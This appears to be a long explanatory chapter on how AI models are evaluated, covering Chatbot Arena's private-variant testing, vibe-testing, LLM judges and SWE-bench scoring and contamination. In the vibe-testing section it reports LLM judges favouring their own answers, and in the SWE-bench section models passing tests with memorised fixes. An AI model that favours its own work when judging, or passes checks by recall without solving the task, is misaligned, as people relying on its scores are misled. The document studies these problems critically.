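Developers could test models on Chatbot Arena under code names and did not have to publish the scores of models they never released. Singh and colleagues collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even when the variants are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Suppose luck typically moves a score by 10 points up or down (a standard deviation of 10). The highest of 27 equally good variants will then score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with their own numbers and got much larger gains. They report these inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

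They also tested this on the real site by submitting the same model twice without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena disputed most of this in a published reply. It pointed out that the simulated gains depend on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that the margins of error of the two identical models overlap. It estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this shrinks towards zero as new people vote.

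Arena is right about the simulation. Its point about overlapping margins of error is less relevant, since the researchers knew the two models were identical. They were showing that a developer who can choose between two equally valid scores can publish the one that came out higher by luck. New votes correct for that luck if there are many of them and the public sees the score after they have come in.

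Private testing has a second effect, which new votes don't correct. If the 27 variants really differ, the developer learns which one voters like best, and that variant will keep winning. Arena says this is good because it helps developers find their best models, but whether it is good depends on what voters reward. The score doesn't show whether a developer has improved its product by picking the variant with the most accurate answers or mainly improved its rank by picking the one with the most emojis.

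The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that an unstated policy of private testing benefited a few companies, and they found no academic laboratory using it. Arena replies that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

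More tests also bring more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received less than a third. To measure the effect of this data, they trained three copies of a model with different shares of it. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival on a set of difficult Arena questions, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, the 70% copy scored slightly lower than the copy with none, at 65.9% against 66.5%. Arena objects that a language model, not people, judged the comparisons on Arena questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would rise in the real ranking. But it does suggest that training on Arena data can make a model better at giving the answers Arena users want without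 improving much else.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which had entered its own models in the ranking. Arena now earns its revenue from evaluation.

### The ranking in 2026

According to Arena, by June 2026 more than 10 million people were using the site each month, and users had cast over 82 million votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that Arena's paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

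The rules are stricter than in 2025. Arena's policy, updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), requires a developer that wants a score before launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, or the model is not public within two weeks of the score, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the public version. The policy addresses what went wrong with Llama 4, but it doesn't meet the first demand of Singh and colleagues, that Arena publish the score of every variant a developer tests.

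In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1526 points, four more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a four-point lead means winning 50.6% of votes between the two models, and the margins of error were larger than four points. The tenth model had 1497 points, so the leader would win only about 54% of votes against it.

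Ranks make such differences look bigger than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 was sixth with 1503 points, while Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from the same company, was 27th with 1482. Despite the 21 places between them, the higher-ranked model would be expected to win only 53% of votes between the two, compared with 50% if they were tied. Because scores are so close, small distortions can change the ranking. The 11 points that Arena attributes to heavy private testing would lift the eighth model to third, though most of that advantage should disappear after tens of thousands of votes.

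The order also depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking for front-end coding, the building of the visible part of websites, and Gemini 4 Carbon was fourth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was fifth there but was not in the top ten for text. Arena also ranks models for video and agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and the agent ranking uses percentages instead of Bradley-Terry scores. Arena still has a style-controlled text ranking too. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti complained that the downloadable copy of this ranking lacked a model from the website's top ten.

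### How numbers travel

Some historians and philosophers think numbers are useful to strangers because they leave out context. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter called quantification a "technology of distance". A number produced by fixed rules can be passed to anyone, including people who would find a local expert's judgement hard to use because they don't share her background or don't trust her. Porter argued that officials adopt strict rules of calculation mainly when outsiders doubt their judgement. US Army engineers, for example, developed cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and interest groups were challenging their dams.

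The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens examined a related process in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998). Commensuration means expressing different qualities on a common scale. It turns differences in kind into differences in amount, and lets people compare things while knowing much less about each. People sometimes resist it on principle. Espeland had studied a Yavapai community in Arizona that refused to treat its land as something money could replace.

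The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that such numbers can change what people value, a process he calls value capture. Someone begins with values that are rich and subtle, or still developing. An institution then offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the person comes to reason from that version instead. In one of his examples, rankings of American law schools, an applicant who might have asked what kind of lawyer she wanted to be, and which school suited that, can now just try to get into the highest-ranked school that will admit her.

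In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems are a pleasure in games and often deadening at work or school. Part of his answer is that players take up a game's goal for a while and can drop it, or change the rules if they aren't enjoying themselves. Institutional scores have to mean the same thing to everyone, so they cannot be adjusted to suit one person, and people cannot easily opt out of them.

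The first part of this argument describes the Arena well. A vote leaves out who asked, what they needed and why they preferred one answer. This omission allows a reader in Beijing to follow a ranking based on conversations in a hundred languages. Analysts can recover some of the context by dividing the votes by language or correcting them for length, because the site stored those details. They can't recover the voters' reasons, because voters only pressed one of four buttons and weren't asked to explain their choice.

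People who game a measure still distinguish it from their real aim. Meta evidently knew the difference between scoring well and making the product it wanted to sell, since it tuned a model to please voters and then released a different one. Value capture would mean that a developer's staff had stopped making this distinction and no longer asked whether the answer voters preferred was any good. The disputes over Llama 4 and private testing don't show whether this has happened.

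Buyers may be more at risk, because they can easily take "first in the Arena" to mean the best model without asking what it is best for. IT之家 warns its readers that the scores reflect subjective preference, that different rankings aren't comparable and that gaps within the margin of error are ties. It then describes a 23-point lead in front-end coding as a clear advantage, although the two models' margins of error were 21 and 12 points, so their ranges overlap.

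### The case for a common number

Without a shared ranking, a buyer would have to choose between dozens of models largely on what their developers say about them. Developers decide which tests to report, and they have an incentive to pick flattering ones. In a blind vote, a small company has a chance to beat a large one whose name would otherwise have impressed voters.

The ranking can also show that voters barely prefer an expensive model to a much cheaper one, which the expensive model's developer is unlikely to advertise. In the November ranking, Claude Fable 5 had 1504 points and cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $50 per million of output. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 1497 points and cost $0.75 and $3.75. The formula implies that voters would prefer Claude Fable 5 in only 51% of contests, although it costs thirteen times as much. A company with ordinary office questions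 could save a lot of money by choosing the cheaper model, though it should first check whether its questions are harder than the average visitor's.

Arena's critics also depend on its shared scores. People could object to Meta's experimental model because its score was public and listed beside everyone else's, and the operators could release the contests behind it. Singh and colleagues based their audit largely on data that the site had made public, and they want Arena to publish more scores and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Porter's history similarly shows that rules of calculation took hold where outsiders were unwilling to accept an expert's word. Scores leave out some useful context, but without them outsiders would have to trust the people who know that context.

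This defence requires the organisation that produces the number to be more trustworthy than the developers. When the project became a company, LMArena promised to remain neutral and open. It now sells evaluations, and the developers it ranks are obvious customers, so outsiders have some reason to want proof that it is keeping its promise. Publishing the private scores would provide part of that proof.

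Even a ranking that no one has manipulated is better for ruling models out than for choosing between the leaders. A model 200 points behind another will lose about three in four votes between them, and few buyers have needs unusual enough to justify ignoring that gap. When models are only 10 points apart, trying them on the buyer's own tasks is a better guide than other users' votes.

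## Users' own informal tests of models

Many people who distrust published scores try a model on their own work to see how it feels to use, which they call vibe-testing. OpenAI's staff did vibe checks on behalf of hundreds of millions of users, but someone who vibe-tests a model usually only has to decide whether it suits her. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues studied how people run these tests and then tried to automate them.

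### What testers look for

The researchers surveyed 51 volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit. Nearly all had a technical background, and about half of those were AI experts. Of all the volunteers, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Most did so by trying tasks from their own work (74%) or comparing different models' answers (65%).

Of those who answered the question, 86% had at least once found a model significantly better or worse than they expected from its scores. This is weak evidence against benchmarks, because a single surprise is enough for a "yes". Someone with a 10% chance of being surprised by any one model has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one surprise in 20 models. When respondents rated how closely their impressions matched benchmark results, from 1 to 7, half chose 5 or 6 and only 23% chose a number below 4.

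When asked what benchmarks fail to measure well, 61% of survey respondents chose fit with their own workflow, 41% style or personality, 34% the handling of vague requests and 32% consistency. Trustworthiness and clarity got 27% each. The survey's introduction had already listed workflow, clarity, tone and ambiguity as things a vibe-tester might notice, which may have influenced the answers. Respondents cared most about correctness, which benchmarks do measure, and 92% named it among the things that matter most to them in an answer.

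The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models, half of them from YouTube and the rest from Reddit, blogs and news sites. One tester wanted an explanation that used cooking to help a non-technical reader, and judged the answers partly by how clear and familiar they felt. The researchers included only comparisons that described a concrete test and gave a subjective opinion, so the collection shows how people vibe-test but not how often. They extracted and classified the tests with the help of two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing.

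Vibe-testing has been defined as a practice in which people adapt both what they test and how they judge the answers, whereas a benchmark fixes both for everyone. Two users can therefore disagree about a model because they asked it for different things, or because they wanted different things from the same answer.

### Automating a vibe-test

To imitate this practice, the researchers built a pipeline for coding problems that starts from a short description of a user. A language model turns the description into a profile of what the user would ask for and value in an answer. The researchers wrote four descriptions themselves, including one of a beginner, an undergraduate who uses a little Python for statistics and wants clear, well-explained code.

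Next, a language model rewrites each benchmark problem as that user might put it. One original problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit, as 13 (1101) and 9 (1001) do. In the rewritten versions, the beginner also asks for an explanation before each block of code, a recap and some small experiments to try, while the advanced developer asks for the code and a very brief note on how it works.

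LLM judges then compare two models' answers on seven qualities, from the user's point of view. They judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, because position can affect their choice. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, that answer wins. Otherwise the result depends on the judges' preferences, weighted by how much the user cares about each quality.

For example, suppose answer A wins on clarity, tone, awareness of context and sounding human, while B wins on workflow fit, mental effort and suiting the user's role. With the weights the researchers chose, the totals are:

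- Beginner: A gets 5 + 1 + 4 + 5 = 15, and B gets 2 + 1 + 4 = 7.
- Advanced developer: A gets 3 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 9, and B gets 5 + 1 + 4 = 10.

The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, on 100 short Python problems. The neutral rewrites are a control that changes the wording, for instance by adding "Perform the following task:", but contains no information about the user.

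| User profile | Original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 went from losing almost every comparison to winning about three-quarters of them. The neutral rewrites had little effect, so rewording alone doesn't explain the reversal. Greater length doesn't fully explain it either, because adding only one to three words, such as "simple", raised the beginner's figure to 0.16, even though most of these prompts were shorter than the neutral rewrites.

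GPT-5.1's win rate on the original prompts, which are the same for every profile, ranges from 0.01 to 0.91 depending only on which user the judges are told to imagine. GPT-5.1 tends to give concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explains things as a tutor would, so judges acting for a beginner prefer GPT-OSS-20B.

GPT-5.1 competes much better when the beginner's prompt asks for explanations, and the four profiles are closer together, between 0.43 and 0.77. A real beginner who tried both models on a bare benchmark problem might therefore reject one that would have suited her if she had said what she needed.

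The judges had strong preferences between the two models, but very little of this concerned correctness. When the researchers counted every problem that both models solved as a tie, about 94% of comparisons on the original prompts were ties, so a pass rate would barely separate the models.

Results differed for other pairs of models. GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner against the older GPT-4o rose from 0.09 to 0.94, but the win rate of the larger of two Qwen3 models against the smaller stayed at 0.54.

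### Whether the judges know the user

GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts, competed and helped judge the results. GPT-OSS-20B also competed and judged. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove the conflict of interest. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, had eight LLM judges rank eight answers at a time. With names hidden, the judges favoured their own answers by about 1.24 places, and showing the names slightly reduced this bias.

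When Itzhak and colleagues excluded judges that were also competing, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner still rose from 0.07 to 0.72. In another check, where Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge, the rate rose only from 0.04 to 0.40, so GPT-5.1 still lost.

The researchers suggest that the missing judge explains the smaller rise. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 wasn't judging when the figure reached 0.72 either. The different rewrites may have mattered, or GPT-OSS-20B, which was still a judge, may have favoured its own answers. Personalisation helped GPT-5.1 considerably in both checks, but whether it reversed the ranking depended on which models did the rewriting and judging.

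Six graduate students also compared answers on behalf of the described users. They agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on original prompts. On personalised prompts, they agreed with the judges 50% of the time and with one another only 40% of the time, when "tie" was also an option. The researchers call the result inconclusive because that part of the study had just eight items and the students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them. The students didn't assess GPT-OSS-20B, so no human judge has checked the reversal in the table.

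The students and the models were both guessing what somebody else wanted, so even good agreement between them would not show that they had guessed correctly. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared such guesses with people's own choices. Given a description of a person, GPT-4 correctly picked which of two chatbot replies that person had preferred in 73% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. On 300 questions from an opinion survey, GPT-4 was right 62% of the time, and other people given the same descriptions were right 63%.

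GPT-4 did much better on the chatbot replies when it reported high confidence. It was correct in 90% of those cases, but they made up only 120 of the 991. A judge that abstains when the description contains too little information might therefore be useful, though it would abstain most of the time.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases about which answer was more personalised and useful. The annotators were computer science students working from other people's profiles, so the figure measures how often the judge matched the students' guesses, which may differ from what the users themselves would have chosen.

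Judges can also mistake a show of familiarity for personalisation. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. An LLM judge rated the personalisation of its answers at 1.78 on a ten-point scale, more than double the 0.81 for ordinary answers, though both scores are very low.

One way to cancel a judge's bias is to assign preferences to simulated users at random. In one run, users who write enthusiastically prefer persuasive answers, and in the next they may dislike them. The reward for an answer is the user's preference multiplied by the judge's score. If the judge scores every answer 0.8 for persuasiveness, the reward is +0.8 when users like persuasion and −0.8 when they dislike it, which averages to zero across runs. A model can average above zero only by learning what these users prefer. But the preferences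 are invented, so a high score doesn't show that real users would be happier.

Itzhak and colleagues have shown that a ranking can depend heavily on how the user is described. They haven't shown that real beginners would give the same ranking as the one for their "beginner", or that descriptions of the user matter as much outside coding or in longer conversations. They built one profile from a real beginner's Reddit posts, and on 25 problems GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 0.04 to 0.68. But language models again did the judging, and asking beginners to choose for themselves would be a better test.

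### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) starts from differences between models instead of a description of a user. It defines a vibe as an axis along which two texts can differ in a way people notice, such as from formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes these axes. Two cheaper models then score each pair as 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the answers are alike.

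A useful vibe must meet three criteria: judges agree about it, it distinguishes the models, and it helps predict which answers users prefer. The second criterion uses the average score, so if model A is friendlier in 60 of 100 pairs and less friendly in 20, the result is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The third excludes differences that users don't care about, as might be the case if a model used the letter "e" unusually often.

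The researchers tried this on Chatbot Arena votes between Llama 3 70B and two rivals, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. Using the vibes, the researchers could identify which model had written an answer 80% of the time and predict the voter's choice 61% of the time. With a list of ten common qualities that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the answers, the figures were 72% and 61%. Searching for vibes therefore made the models easier to tell apart but didn't improve predictions of voters' choices.

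Voters' preferences also depended on the task. Responses with humour and expressive emotion tended to win votes on writing requests but lose them on science and coding. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations don't show that a vibe caused the preference.

They also tested the system against a list, compiled with help from 200 people, of differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. The system found most of the differences but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. People who vibe-test a model on a subject they don't know well can easily miss this too, because an invented fact can sound as clear and friendly as a true one.

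### Small samples and familiar names

Someone testing a model for herself doesn't have to guess her own preferences, but she will probably try only a few tasks. Suppose model A gives her the better answer on 60% of her tasks. If she tries five, model B will still win the majority about 32% of the time, and if she tries 25, about 15% of the time. If A is better on 90% of her tasks, it will win the majority of five more than 99% of the time. She can therefore detect a large difference with a short informal test, but she can't reliably choose between two similar models.

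Small samples also make it hard to measure how much tastes differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average rank correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, but 0.43 with Elo, a chess method that updates scores after each contest. They conclude that a single ranking fails most users.

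But each user submitted only about 59 requests on average, and there were 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's votes. Even if all users had identical tastes, chance would make their rankings differ. The researchers tested whether the correlations differed from zero. It would have been more useful to compare them with the correlation expected from users with identical tastes and so few votes. The two methods also gave very different results from the same votes, which is another reason for caution.

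When votes are scarce, a person's preferences can be predicted from other information. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted Elo scores from the topics and style of people's requests, with 35% less error than assuming everyone had average tastes. However, they measured this on 18 users whose results had also helped them choose the prediction method, so the improvement may be overstated. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) describes another approach, in which small models learn to recognise different preferences and rank chatbots accordingly.

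Vibe-testers also usually know which model they are using. If they expect the famous or expensive one to be better, they may read its answers more generously. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found a similar bias in LLM judges, where false labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points and could reverse a ranking. That doesn't show how large the effect is in people, but testers can easily guard against it by asking a colleague to hide the names.

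Users' expectations can also change while a model stays the same, as they did when Arena voters became harder to please. Long experience with a tool doesn't necessarily help users judge it, because even developers can be mistaken about whether a tool makes them faster.

### Turning the judgement into a metric

Automation makes some of these errors easier to control. A pipeline can run the same test on hundreds of problems, swap the order of the answers and hide the models' names. It can also change the prompt while keeping the judging the same, as Itzhak and colleagues did, to see how much each affects the result. A person who vibe-tests two models usually adapts the prompt and the judging at the same time, and so can't tell which made the difference.

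The pipeline leaves out much of what people wanted from vibe-testing. Of the six qualities that survey respondents most often said benchmarks miss, it measures workflow fit, style and clarity, but not consistency, trustworthiness or the handling of vague requests. About 45% of respondents deliberately give a model vague instructions to see how it responds, which the pipeline can't test because its personalised prompts spell out what the user wants.

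Fixing the weights in advance is also a problem because someone trying a new model may only discover what matters to her when an answer annoys her. The beginner's profile also gives the highest possible weight to sounding human, and the human and LLM judges agreed on that quality only 39% of the time, even on original prompts. The weights made little difference in this case, because GPT-5.1's win rate still rose from 0.04 to 0.73 when every quality counted equally.

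When asked about an automated test, 33% of respondents said they would use one and 51% said "maybe", but 49% refused to let the researchers publish their prompts. Whatever the respondents' reasons, developers cannot train a model on a prompt they have never seen, but they can once it is part of a public benchmark.

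## Code that passes its tests: automatic scores and maintainers' judgement

Vibe-testers care most about correctness, which looks easiest to measure in software because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Large software projects also have automatic tests, small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. An evaluator can use these tests to score hundreds of a model's answers without asking anyone's opinion.

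### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. In such projects, people report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for the code, then decide whether to merge the patch into the official version. Every SWE-bench problem is an issue that a merged patch has already resolved.

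OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue
- tests that already passed and should still pass, which show whether the patch has broken something else.

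The model solves the problem only if its patch passes every test, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

Some of the issues in the original SWE-bench were vague, and some of the tests rejected good patches. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. AI developers soon routinely reported scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, when launching a model.

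A score of 60% means the model can resolve 60% of the issues in a real project only if maintainers would accept the patches that pass the tests and reject the ones that fail. Researchers have found exceptions in both cases.

### Patches that pass but aren't good enough

METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, compared test results with a fuller review in its *Research Update* (2025). Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 issues from two large projects, which had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude's patches passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but the researchers read 15 of the patches and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

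Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems, such as being hard to read or maintain. One didn't correctly do what the issue asked. The researchers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair each of the four, roughly a third of the time the original work took. Such a patch could still save time if reading and understanding it took less than the other 50 minutes or so.

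Four patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) therefore recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues, and nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from people, though they may sometimes have guessed. The researchers told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

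Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR treats this as the most a model could be expected to achieve and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of patches that maintainers would merge, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. If T is the average test score and M the average share that maintainers would merge, then:

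- T − M = 34.9
- T − M/0.68 = 24.2

These give a T of about 58% and an M of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers would therefore have merged about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would still be about 16 to 30 points.

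The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches were poor code, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't correctly resolve the issue, so the tests had missed some functional failures as well as problems of style. The reasons varied by model. The maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's were rejected only for code quality, which is progress that the merge rate doesn't measure. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

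The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. The projects may have different standards, or the only pytest maintainer in the study may have been unusually strict.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets a reviewer's comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems, and newer models may do better even without such instructions.

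The human baseline also gives reason for caution about the maintainers' judgement. They rejected about a third of the human patches, which their own projects had accepted, although they rated these patches on average as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Standards may have changed since the projects merged the patches, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. Still, if the decision depends partly on which maintainer is reviewing, it is a less reliable measure than a test that gives the same result every time, even though it is closer to what people want to know.

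### Tests that reject good patches

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

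They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one issue, for example, the task is to make a diagram tool take account of the type labels in Python code. The tests try to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name will fail.

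In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function with one patch. The issue given to the model described only one of these bugs, but the model had to pass the tests for all three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, and there may be more among the unaudited ones. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

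Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged all the original fixes. Merging is evidence that those fixes were good, but it isn't evidence that their tests would accept a different good fix.

METR also found few valid patches among those that had failed the tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid ones for only one issue. The patches weren't a random sample, and the maintainers applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's engineers. A patch can work correctly, fail a narrow test and still be too untidy to merge. OpenAI would count that as a fault in the test, but METR would not.

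### Where the benchmark stands now

Another problem with SWE-bench Verified is that its issues and solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some problems. GPT-5.2 produced one fix in full when given only a short phrase from the issue.

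Narrow tests and remembered answers distort scores more together than separately. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had a setting with that name. A model that has seen the answer can therefore pass a narrow test that a good programmer might fail without seeing it.

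OpenAI had a competitive interest in the audit's outcome, since Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of the benchmark's history. But it published examples that anyone can check and reported contamination in its own models too. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

OpenAI suggested using SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination. But the technology site NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public problems. A high score on either benchmark is still some evidence that a model can write working code, but a lead of a few points may reflect faulty tests or memorised answers.

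### Developers' impressions and their recorded times

If tests can mislead, a developer may prefer to trust her own experience of working with a model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) gives a reason for caution. It reports a randomised trial with 16 developers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

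The developers listed real issues they wanted to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each issue to be done with AI allowed or forbidden. Because the list was set in advance, nobody could seem more productive by splitting one job into three. The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

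The researchers calculated the effect of AI as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Issues took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

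The developers recorded their own working times, so they mainly misjudged how long an issue would have taken without AI. Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must believe the issue would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119/0.8). She can't check this because she does the work only once, but random assignment provides the comparison she lacks.

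The same developers were wrong about the effect of the tool, but they were reasonably good at judging which issues would take longest. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't.

Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting for the AI's answers and reviewing them, although developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, though the researchers found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown. If they did, their impression may still have been right about effort, which also matters to people at work.

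The trial was small and tested AI where it was least likely to help, on large projects with high standards and developers who knew the code very well. Becker and colleagues say that AI could still save a lot of time on a new project or unfamiliar code. Comparing average times gives a slowdown of 34%, which the researchers reduced to 19% because the issues with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder.

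### Newer tools and a harder measurement

The 2025 figure no longer applies to current tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer AI agents. The table compares the results of the two trials. A negative figure means tasks took less time when AI was allowed.

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
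| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably was saving developers time by early 2026, and that the true effect was larger than the trial found. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore lacked many of the people and tasks that AI was expected to help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off.

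Recording time had also become harder, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. As the tools improved, a method that had worked in early 2025 became less informative about them.

Surveys are easier to run, but they depend on the kind of estimate that developers got wrong in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of value produced were only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording. Someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI she might not have thought the dashboard worth building.

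Even the lower estimates may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. The researchers could inspect public work by two of them, and were confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, though they may also have become too sceptical or done different work.

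### More code and fewer releases

A company that distrusts its employees' impressions may count what they produce instead, but the result depends heavily on what it counts. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, shows this using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier.

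The table shows estimated output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of what it would have been without them. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

| Measure | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
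| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

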